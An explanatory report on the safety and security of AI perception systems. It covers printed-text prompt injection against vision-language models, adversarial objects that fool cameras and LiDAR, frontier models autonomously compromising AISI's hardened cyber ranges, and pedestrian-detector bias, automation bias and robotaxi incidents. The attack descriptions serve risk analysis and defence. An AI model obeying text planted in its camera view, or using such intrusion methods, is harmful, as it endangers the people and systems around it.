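| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o detected the note less often than Gemini but followed it more often, so the attack had similar success rates against both models. A warning in the instructions therefore helped Gemini much more than GPT-4o. Masking all text in the picture stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a warehouse robot from reading shelf labels and could hide a genuine warning.

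The experiment used still photographs, and no arm moved. Its 5,670 trials were ten repeats of 567 combinations of picture, command and model, with settings that make a model answer almost the same way each time, so they provide less evidence than 5,670 independent trials would. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The notes were fixed in advance, so the zeros in the last column show only how masking works against attackers who don't know about it. Attackers who did know might try text that the masking software fails to detect.

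*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on a moving ground vehicle with a camera. Researchers placed text around the vehicle, and the attacks had success rates above 80%, even when they varied the distance and lighting.

### Several sensors at once

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested robot models against an object designed to disrupt them. The robots' success rate fell by 14.3% to 18.6% when one camera could see the object, and by 31.2% to 39.9% when three could, because each extra camera gave the object another way to influence the model. Adding cameras, the usual engineering response to an unreliable sensor, therefore did not protect the robots from this attack.

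Researchers have fooled different types of sensor at once, although combining types, as Egawa and Mariani recommend, should make this harder. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a 3D-printed object deceived a camera and a LiDAR (laser scanner) in 2021, and that a single object deceived a camera, a LiDAR and a radar in a 2024 study.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied an attack that makes camera and LiDAR agree on an object that doesn't exist. They inserted false cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded street scenes, and the detection system accepted 342 of them (85.5%). However, they took the phantoms from recordings of real cars and people and assumed that the attacker had already got matching signals into both sensors, so 85.5% is the success rate of only the last and probably easiest step. The result still shows that a system which trusts an object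 because two sensors agree has little protection once an attacker controls both.

Using different types of sensors still makes an attack harder. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, finds that camera attacks mostly use physical objects, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tend to assume inside knowledge of the system. Adding a LiDAR to the truck would probably stop an attack by a worker with a printed pattern on his jacket, but engineers could no longer justify multiplying the camera and LiDAR failure rates to estimate how often both fail together.

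### AI models as attackers

To change the truck's software or poison its training data, an outsider would usually have to get into a company network first. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in the 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested completed a test on a smaller, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

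The models received a goal and no further help, and they did their own security research to reach it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports. The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
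- One group of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. This estimate does not apply to a company whose staff notice an intruder within 15 hours and disconnect him. But a human expert steering the model, a bigger budget or better tools could make the attack stronger.

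Zero Energy also had no machinery. AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, is more like the truck. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In July, AISI noted that its ranges still had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

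### Why a success rate is not a risk

Suppose a staged test shows that an attack on the truck's camera works half the time. The yearly number of collisions from such attacks is

collisions per year = attempts per year × success rate

With one attempt per century in each warehouse, this gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, five times the tolerable rate of 0.001. With one attempt per 10,000 years, it gives 0.00005, a twentieth of the tolerable rate. The 0.5 comes from the test, but the test doesn't show how often people would attempt an attack, because the researchers chose the number of attempts. In service, the frequency depends on who has a grudge or a bonus at stake, how much an attack costs and whether instructions are circulating.

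The 0.5 may not carry over either, as the sign experiments showed. Staged attacks can prove that a weakness exists and help compare defences, but they can't supply the missing figure in a SIL calculation. Security standards mostly avoid the problem by rating how difficult an attack is rather than how often it will happen.

### Threat analysis and impact rating

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cybersecurity for road vehicles, describes a method that also suits the truck. Analysts list what needs protection, such as the network's parameters and the stored pictures. They describe the possible damage, the threats that could cause it and the paths an attacker could take. Then they rate the impact of each damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The ratings below are invented.

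| What the attacker does | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alters the network so that it misses people | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
| Makes the trucks brake for people who aren't there | Moderate | Major | Severe | Negligible |
| Copies the stored pictures of workers | Negligible | Moderate | Negligible | Severe |

A functional safety analysis would include the first scenario, perhaps part of the second, and none of the third. ISO/SAE 21434 already gives engineers a way to rate a loss of privacy alongside a crushed leg. It has no formula for combining the four ratings, which avoids the weighting problem that Koopman objects to. But it lets analysts drop a category if they can argue that its impact is less critical than another's, so a privacy harm that occurs with an injury can drop out of the analysis. The categories also cover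 only harm to road users, which again leaves out the patient waiting for an ambulance.

Next, analysts rate how feasible each attack is. One option in the standard is to consider the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that the attacker needs. The AISI results affect this rating, because if a model can do in 15 hours and for $168 what an analyst had assumed would take a team of specialists, the old rating is wrong. Zorz reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments for this reason. Attacks that require a person to wear a printed pattern in the aisle are less affected, because a language model can help only with the design.

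IEC 62443, the series for industrial systems, covers the network around the truck. Engineers group parts of the system with similar security needs into zones, control the connections between zones, and keep safety-related equipment apart from the rest. They give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 against attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources and high motivation. A security level describes an attacker and, unlike a SIL, has no failure rate attached. AI also makes this scale harder to apply, because the levels are based on the assumption that skill and resources increase together.

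CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) adds AI-specific advice for operators of industrial plants. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. The guidance is voluntary and defines "safety" as functional safety throughout. It advises operators to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access to the control network. It also warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. CISA bases this warning on the models' unreliability and the risk that they invent information, but the experiments with printed notes also support it.

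### Resolving conflicts between safety and security

Security measures can interfere with safety. A password on a truck's emergency stop would keep intruders from using it, but it would also block a worker trying to help a colleague under the truck. Safety measures can also weaken security. A truck that stops at the slightest doubt is safe, but it gives attackers an easy way to halt work in the warehouse.

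IEC TR 63069, the guidance that Ladkin called "awful", has three principles for such cases. Security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should be compatible. It also lets safety engineers assume a "security environment", a setting that the security team keeps protected, so that they don't have to analyse every attack. This is practical, but the safety analysis then depends on the assumption being correct. If an intruder gets into the camera, somebody has to tell the safety engineers that their calculation no longer applies. Because TR 63069 is a technical report, it recommends weighing safety against security without requiring any particular result.

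Suppose the truck's camera supplier announces a flaw that lets outsiders take over the camera through its network connection, and supplies a patch. The truck's safety approval covers one exact configuration of hardware and software, and approving a new one normally takes eight weeks. The security team wants to install the patch the same night, but the safety team doesn't want untested code that could affect the brakes.

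Both teams have good reasons. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, so waiting eight weeks is dangerous. But if the patch delays each picture by 0.15 seconds, a truck at 2 metres per second travels another 0.3 metres before it starts to brake. Neither team can calculate its risk, because there is no failure rate for an untested patch and no attack rate for a new flaw. It therefore makes more sense to look for a temporary measure that reduces both risks than to compare two guesses.

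The company could block incoming connections to the trucks and limit the trucks to walking pace. CISA similarly recommends that operators be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. The speed limit must not depend on a computer that the attacker could reach through the camera, or the attacker could remove it. A mechanical limiter would be best, and it works equally well against attackers and untested software. Deliveries will be slower for a while, so whoever decides this needs authority over production as well as safety and security.

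That leaves time to test the patch on one truck. If the patch changes only the code for the network connection and not the model's parameters, engineers can run the same recorded pictures through the old and new versions. If the detections match, the earlier evidence about detection still largely holds. The engineers then have to measure the delay, repeat the braking tests and check that the truck starts up safely. After that, an assessor can review the change instead of the whole truck. This might take days rather than weeks if the manufacturer and the assessor have agreed beforehand which changes qualify.

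A weakness in the model itself is much harder to fix quickly. Retraining the network to resist a printed pattern changes its parameters. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that even fine-tuning makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete, because it changes the system's behaviour. The company would have to repeat the roughly 1,500 trials behind its 0.2% target, along with those for any separate group limits. The trucks would have to stay at walking pace until those trials were complete.

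Once the assessor has approved the new configuration, both teams should update their analyses. The safety engineers add the compromised camera as a possible failure, and the security team revises its feasibility rating. CISA likewise advises operators to include AI failures and attacks on AI in their functional safety procedures and incident plans. Comparing the old and new versions also requires recorded pictures, which the company may have promised to delete within a minute. The company would therefore need a permanent set of test pictures of consenting volunteers before the next urgent patch arrives.

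## Experiments on unequal protection and on people's reliance on AI

Even when nobody attacks the truck, its miss rate could be much higher for one group of people than the average shows. Researchers have looked for such differences in the networks that detect pedestrians for cars.

### Children, women and skin tone

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street pictures from four collections. Four of the detectors recognise objects of all kinds, and four specialise in pedestrians. One collection already had labels for skin tone. For age and sex, two people labelled each pedestrian independently, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers left out pedestrians who were under 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden, because nobody could label them with confidence.

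The researchers used a z-test to judge whether a gap between two groups' miss rates could be due to chance. The test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if both groups had the same true miss rate. The researchers called a gap significant if this probability was below 5%.

On average, the detectors missed 46.57% of children and 26.91% of adults, a gap of 19.67 percentage points. They missed 38.58% of dark-skinned people and 31.05% of light-skinned people, a gap of 7.52 points. The gap between women and men was 1.1 points, which was not significant.

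The skin-tone finding gave the paper its original title, but in the revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the skin-tone gap is only 0.44 points. The gap between children and adults is almost unchanged at 20.14 points. Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had produced nearly all of the original skin-tone gap. Each missed about 39% of dark-skinned people and at most 11% of light-skinned people, while the other six had an average gap of about a quarter of a point. In the revised paper, YOLOX misses fewer than 6% of either group at every level of image contrast. Between the two versions, the miss rates for children fell for the four general detectors but did not change for the four pedestrian detectors, so the team probably corrected how it ran the general ones.

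This does not settle whether detection is poorer for people with darker skin. An earlier paper, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), also found that it was, and Li and colleagues' dataset contains only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. But the 7.5-point figure is out of date, because Li and colleagues have replaced it.

In the 2023 version, the detectors missed women and men equally often by day, but at night they missed 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, six of them significantly. The gap between children and adults also grew at night, from 22 to 27 points, but the night pictures contain only about 70 children. Each detector's miss rate for those children is therefore uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the increase could be due to chance. The gap between children and adults is itself clear, since it was significant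 in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and picture collection.

Choosing a detector by its gap can also be misleading. The figures below come from a check in the revised paper that used all the children and a random four-fifths of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Children's rate divided by adults' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
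| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 12.9 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

CSP has the smallest gap between its miss rates for children and adults, but it misses almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. A buyer who wanted the most equal treatment would pick CSP, and children would be worse off. A limit on each group's miss rate avoids this mistake, because a detector cannot meet it by missing more adults.

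### Size, posture and thresholds

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap mainly to body size. Children take up fewer pixels than adults, and the pedestrians whom the detectors miss also tend to take up fewer pixels. Simulator tests in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) support this explanation. The detectors did worse on child-sized figures, but the difference disappeared when the figures were close to the car.

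Miss rates depend on posture and hidden joints as well as size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, comparing postures instead of demographic groups. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or knees bent. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, and somebody crossing the road in front of a car usually appears from the side. Hidden legs had the largest effect, with the miss rate rising by 21.1 points on average when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist. All these gaps kept their direction among people taller than 110 pixels.

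In the warehouse, the corresponding case is a worker standing still behind a low pallet. A developer who tested only for age, sex and skin tone would miss the problem, because nothing about the worker herself is unusual.

A shortage of training pictures is the usual explanation for such gaps, and it surely contributes to them. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, although straight elbows were three times as common in the study's pictures. Most of the detectors had trained on a different collection, so this is not a direct test, but it suggests that a group can be common and still hard to detect. A bent arm may give the detector a more distinctive outline.

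Developers also affect the gaps when they set the confidence threshold. A detector scores each possible person from 0 to 1, and the system ignores anything below the threshold. The detector F2DNet missed 11.4% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 39.5% at 0.75, and the gap between the two leg positions grew from 2.9 to 10.8 percentage points. An engineer who raises the threshold to stop the truck from braking for shadows may therefore make its protection less equal without having considered groups.

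### From a missed picture to an injury

These miss rates measure missed detections in single pictures, but a vehicle takes many pictures as it approaches a person. The risk of injury depends on whether the vehicle detects the person in time.

Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 3 metres to stop: 1 metre before braking and 2 metres while braking. If it detects standing people at 20 metres and crouching people at 8, a picture-by-picture test would show a large gap, but the truck would stop in time for both. If it detected crouching people only at 2.5 metres, it would hit them. The simulator result for nearby figures is therefore reassuring, at least for slow vehicles, but a fast car needs to detect a child from much farther away.

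Tests of complete cars come closer to measuring protection, because they include the brakes. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes 167 runs in which three 2023 models drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The tests, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The table gives each car's average speed reduction with low beams and the crosswalk lighting that the US government recommends. The figures are from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

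| Car | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs and joints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, in any lighting. Such strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, and road workers wear similar ones, though on bright orange or yellow clothing. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the systems detected the strips as separate pieces rather than as a human form. They made at most three runs per condition in each crossing direction and did no significance tests, so the exact percentages mean little. But neither car braked in any run with strips, and the Subaru's results show that the problem is avoidable.

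AAA, the American motoring association, tested four car models from 2024 and 2025 for its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). The cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions, compared with none in its similar tests of 2019. High-visibility clothing did no harm by day, but at night its effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. A warehouse company that requires its staff to wear reflective vests should therefore test whether the truck detects people wearing them.

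Injuries also depend on where and when people walk. *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States* found that, among pedestrians killed from 2012 to 2017, Black and Native American people were significantly more likely than white people to have died in darkness. According to IIHS, automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. So a detector that worked equally well for all skin tones could still protect these groups less, because it works worst in the dark, where a larger share of their deaths occur. A higher death rate in one group would also not prove that a detector was at fault.

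A car can also detect a pedestrian and still not yield. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language and vision-language models for the racial and gender biases that researchers have found in human drivers. A miss rate would not reveal such a bias, because the pedestrian has already been detected when the model decides whether to stop.

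### Retraining and testing by group

Developers who find a gap usually try to add pictures of the group that the network misses, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a paper on face detection, notes that earlier studies of image classification found darker-skinned people and women at a disadvantage regardless of how researchers had balanced the data. Li and colleagues varied the proportions of adults and children in the test pictures only, and the gap hardly changed. This rules out the mix of people in the test as an explanation, but does not show whether a better mix in training would help.

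Retraining can also move the problem elsewhere. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a general detector, on pictures of pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.25, the results were as follows.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall miss rate | 19.8% | 22.9% |
| Extra misses when the left ankle is hidden | 32.7 points | 20.9 points |
| Extra misses from the side, compared with from behind | 3.7 points | 7.9 points |

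They correctly conclude that the extra training reduced bias for most attributes. But it more than doubled the disadvantage of people seen from the side, and the detector missed more people overall at this threshold, though it missed fewer with no threshold. A team that tracked only hidden legs would have seen only an improvement.

Testing every group again after each change would remedy that, but it requires group labels. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic lights that adapt to slow walkers, found no labels for elderly people, wheelchair users or children in three common pedestrian datasets, and identified only one public dataset that had them. *InsightBoard* (2026) presents a tool that shows developers a detector's results for each group during training. In its pilot data, skin tone was unknown for 6,614 of 10,344 people, or 64%. If the unlabeled people are mostly those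 in poor light or far away, comparing the rest leaves out the cases where a gap between groups is most likely. The truck's maker would probably have to stage its own tests with wheelchair users, which would cost more than downloading pictures but would also let it measure stopping distances.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

Companies often respond to doubts about a neural network by having a person check its output. Whether this helps depends on what people do when the network is wrong. Some of the clearest experiments on this come from radiology, because later tests can establish whether a patient had cancer.

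In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
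| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did much better than the others but still got more than half of the images wrong. The experiment used a simulated AI that was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Readers always had a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how accurate they would be without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also discusses some of these limits.

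A newer experiment, which a University of Nottingham team published in the journal *Radiology* on 14 July 2026, fills that gap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (ten) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. The readers and the cancers were the same both times, so difficult images cannot explain the drop. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order could have had some effect, but practice would more likely have improved their results than worsened them.

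The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers fixated on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, a statistically significant but very small change. That seems unlikely to explain why they missed so many more cancers. They may have looked at much the same places but judged them differently because the tool had marked nothing there.

False alarms did less harm. For healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear in 39% of cases with AI and only 21% without it. People seem better at rejecting a mark they can examine than at noticing that a mark is missing.

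AI support can still make radiologists better at detecting cancer overall, as it did in an experiment reported by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, in which 12 radiologists read images from 150 women. People also differ in how much they follow AI. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the right ones. The same paper cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement. All these experiments are short, so they do not show what happens to people's skills over months of use.

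### Why a supervisor is not an independent layer

Suppose the warehouse company employs a supervisor who watches the truck's camera on a screen, with a box around every person the network has detected, and can press a stop button. The network misses 0.2% of the people who enter the aisle. In a test with ordinary pictures and no boxes, the supervisor misses 5%. An engineer who treats the two as independent multiplies the rates:

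0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

That would make the supervisor worth a risk reduction factor of 20. But the second number should be the probability that the supervisor misses somebody whom the network has already missed:

probability that both miss = probability that the network misses × probability that the supervisor misses, given that the network has missed

This conditional probability is higher for two reasons. The people the network misses are often hard for anyone to see, such as somebody crouching in a dark raincoat. The supervisor may also take the absence of a box to mean that nobody is there.

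The Nottingham experiment measured the second effect separately. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, readers missed 29% when they worked alone and 61% when they could see the AI's marks. If the supervisor behaved like these readers, the probability that the AI and the supervisor both miss would be 0.00058 without the boxes and 0.00122 with them. The factor would drop from 20 to 3.4 because of the shared difficulty, then to 1.6 because of the boxes.

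The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives similar values. Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, which cuts the risk by a factor of 1.8, and inexperienced ones corrected 19.8%, a factor of 1.2. A person would have to correct nine out of ten of the machine's errors to match the gate switch in the earlier example, which cuts the risk by a factor of ten.

These factors do not transfer directly to a warehouse. A supervisor might do better, because recognising a person is easier than recognising a tumour. But the radiologists met a wrong suggestion every few images, while the supervisor might wait years for one and would have only seconds to react. Claiming a factor of ten would require a test in which the network misses people and the supervisor doesn't know when. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology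 societies note that recent studies question whether humans and AI will catch each other's errors.

### Changing the display or the order of work

One possible remedy is to show people why the AI reached its conclusion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Less experienced radiologists benefited more from the heatmaps, but each level of experience had only two radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which explanations did not fully make up for a biased model. Heatmaps are also less useful against missed cancers, because they draw attention to what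 the AI has found.

The Nottingham team instead advises vendors to choose algorithms and thresholds that miss as few cancers as possible, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But it also advises against increasing the number of marks, because readers took longer when there were more, with a median of 25 seconds when the tool showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Lowering the threshold alone would normally add marks, so vendors would probably need a better algorithm to do both. On the truck, a lower threshold would make protection more equal if the network behaves like F2DNet, but it would also cause more unnecessary stops.

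The most direct way to prevent people from following AI is to have them decide before they see its answer. AuntMinnieEurope reports a proposal that radiologists first read the images without AI and write down their result. In countries where two radiologists read every mammogram, the AI can instead replace one of them and work separately. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes this arrangement from AI that advises the reader directly. Both arrangements remove the influence of the AI's marks as long as the first opinion isn't changed. They don't remove difficulties that the radiologist and the AI share, and a person still has to read every image in full, which is much of the work that hospitals hope AI will save.

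A truck supervisor does not have time to read the camera picture twice, because the truck travels 50 metres in the 25 seconds it takes to read a mammogram. The company could remove the boxes from the screen, but the supervisor would then have to watch, without help, an aisle that is almost always empty. The switch on the aisle gate is a better second layer because it does not depend on the camera picture or on what anyone believes about the network.

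## Records and field studies of deployed systems

Researchers who test an attack or a detector know how many trials they ran. Records of deployed systems include only the events that somebody noticed and wrote down, and a count of those events means little without the number of occasions when they could have happened. But the records contain events that no experimenter would have thought to stage.

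### Fire engines and robotaxis in San Francisco

By 8 August 2023, San Francisco's firefighters had filed 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work. Cruise and Waymo were running robotaxis in the city at the time. Firefighters first used "Unusual Occurrence" forms, which the fire department renamed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June, according to Mission Local (2023). Most of the reports dated from May or later, when the two companies were expanding, but firefighters may also have become more willing to file them.

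Many of the cars obstructed fire crews. On 7 June, one blocked an engine inside its station for over eight minutes. In July, a Cruise car stopped outside a burning apartment building and obstructed both places where a ladder truck could have set up. Another stood next to an engine at a fire for about half an hour. Other cars moved when they should have stopped. A firefighter smashed the window of one that kept advancing towards people and hoses, and another drove over hoses and caused several thousand dollars in damage.

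The damaged hoses count as harm under IEC 61508 but not under ISO 26262. Blocking a fire engine is not in itself harm under either standard, but its consequences can be. An injury caused by the delay counts as harm under both. If the delay injures nobody but lets a fire destroy more of a building, that damage counts only under IEC 61508.

The fire department's total later rose to 74 incidents. Koopman and Widen note that nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. This is weak evidence that the incidents were harmless, because it is hard to know how a patient would have fared if the ambulance had arrived two minutes earlier.

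Eleven of the 74 incidents, or 15%, happened near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. That is a large share for its area, but emergency calls there are among the most frequent in the country. If the district accounted for 15% of the city's calls, a robotaxi would be no more likely to obstruct a call there than elsewhere. Residents would still bear more of the risk, because they need emergency services more often.

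The city also lacked a full count of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly. By August 2023, it had received almost 600 reports, which City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) called "likely a fraction" of the true number. Cruise and Waymo did not disclose their own counts. In September, two members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to collect data on blocked lanes, interference with emergency services and cars that staff had to retrieve (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). Two years later, the county transportation authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (SFCTA, 2025) found that state rules still lacked sufficient transparency and performance standards.

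### A safe state that blocks the road

The warehouse truck is usually safe when it stands still, because nobody urgently needs to get past it. A robotaxi that stops when it is unsure may avoid hitting a pedestrian, but it can also block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen use such cases to argue that a car can reduce its own crash risk while increasing the risk to society.

An engineer who defined the safety function as "stop when uncertain" would record many of these stops as successes. But a stop on a public road that is safe for ten seconds can be dangerous if it lasts ten minutes, so the analysis has to consider where the car stops, how long it stays there and who needs the road.

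In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. It called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term that ISO 21448 also uses, and added that such scenes are not rare "edge cases". After this letter, a developer would have difficulty defending the view that blocked ambulances are a customer service problem, but the letter did not change any standard's definition of harm.

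### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a remote employee a request to confirm that they can proceed. From about 5 p.m., the cars sent so many requests that some waited at junctions for much longer than usual. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

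Waymo and the city both reported figures to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The table combines Waymo's account (2026) with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Measure | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of at least two minutes in the same period | 1,593 | Waymo |
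| Stops that ended with staff or others retrieving the car | Up to 64 | SFMTA, from Waymo's percentage |
| Separate incidents in the city's records, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 | SFMTA |
| Incidents the previous Saturday | 6 | SFMTA |
| Incidents in which cars blocked public transport | 7 | SFMTA |
| Cars that emergency workers moved themselves | 2 | Waymo |
| Incidents in which emergency workers moved cars | At least 4 | SFMTA |

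Waymo counted about 38 long stops for every incident in the city's records. Its count includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic, and one incident could involve several cars, so the ratio doesn't show how many problems the city missed. The true number of harmful stops is probably somewhere between the two figures. The city could narrow the range if it knew where each car had stopped and for how long, but Waymo has claimed confidentiality for those details.

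The city's own count misses more incidents the worse the emergency is, because its staff put emergency work before paperwork. SFMTA reports that transit controllers heard about more blocked vehicles than appear in the records.

One ambulance left for a call at 5:14 p.m. and encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not describe what happened to the patient. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. They also handled about 40% more emergency calls than average that day, although most of those did not involve driverless cars.

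The 829 systems were otherwise separate, but they all relied on the same remote employees. In an invented example, 800 cars each need one minute of help every hour. If the requests arrive evenly, 14 employees can keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask for help every six minutes, the company needs 134. With too few employees, the fleet can come to a standstill even though each car works exactly as before. Two cameras that share a network have a similar weakness.

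Koopman told the Associated Press that the stranding looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, as Newsday reports, and that Waymo should have suspended its service earlier. A functional safety analysis limited to the car could easily overlook such a failure. Analysts would be more likely to catch it if they included the remote staff in the system, as Koopman and Widen do when they apply ISO 26262 to robotaxis.

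Waymo told the Commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues for the agency's new rules to address. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell its cars that an area has no power. These are sensible remedies for the next power cut, but an earthquake or a telephone outage could overload the staff in other ways. SFMTA therefore wants companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with the city.

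On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries. Functional safety would cover the suspected failure and might count the stops as the correct response to it.

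### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that film every vehicle that illegally passes them, so the school district has much better records than San Francisco's firefighters. In a letter, the district (Austin ISD) listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the 2025–26 school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had told the district that it had updated its software. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

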